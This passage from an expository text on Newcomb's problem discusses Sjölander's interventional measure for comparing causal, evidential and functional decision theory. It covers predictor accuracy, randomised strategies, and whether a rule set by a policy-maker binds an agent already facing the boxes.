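The predictor's past accuracy does not reveal Δ. A predictor that uses only age and education might be right about 99% of people as they are now. If a policy-maker then taught everyone CDT, the forecasts would stay the same, and each person would gain an extra $1,000 by two-boxing. If the predictor could instead detect the change in reasoning, its forecasts would change too, and teaching CDT would cost people $979,000 on average. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to change people's decision rules and see how the predictor responds.

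A random rule can do better than either theory. If the predictor forecasts two-boxing only for people who are more likely than not to two-box, people who toss a fair coin will always find the million and will average $1,000,500. More generally, let q(p) be the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing for people who two-box with probability p. Sjölander finds that the best intermediate rule is where the slope of q equals x / z. The slope must also be increasing there, because otherwise the rule could be the worst one nearby.

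### Whether the policy-maker's answer binds the agent

Sjölander's measure evaluates the policy-maker's choice of a rule, which differs from the choice of an agent already facing the boxes. The policy-maker sets the rule before the predictor acts, so the rule affects the prediction. A causal decision theorist setting the policy would teach people to one-box whenever Δ exceeded 0.001. This recommendation comes from an interventional calculation, so it does not support EDT's way of evaluating acts.

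The timing of the intervention matters in Sjölander's framework. If a policy-maker imposed a rule after the predictor had filled the boxes, the rule could not influence the forecast. Δ would be zero, and CDT would do better by $1,000. Causal decision theorists think an agent facing the boxes is in this position.

Sjölander rejects E[U_a] as a measure because it compares acts rather than the theories that select them, and he challenges critics to offer an objective alternative. The critics could use his measure but set the rule at the moment of choice. Schwarz notes that defenders of FDT instead judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent. This standard favours setting the rule earlier.

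A defender of FDT could also object to the claim that the agent's rule changes after the prediction. If the predictor is accurate because it has modelled the agent's deliberation, it has already accounted for any argument that would lead the agent to switch to two-boxing. The late switch would then be part of the behaviour the predictor forecast, not an intervention from outside. The causal theorist can grant this and still point out that the box already either contains the money or doesn't. They would still disagree about whether a deliberating agent should regard itself as changing its rule or as finding out what its rule has been all along.
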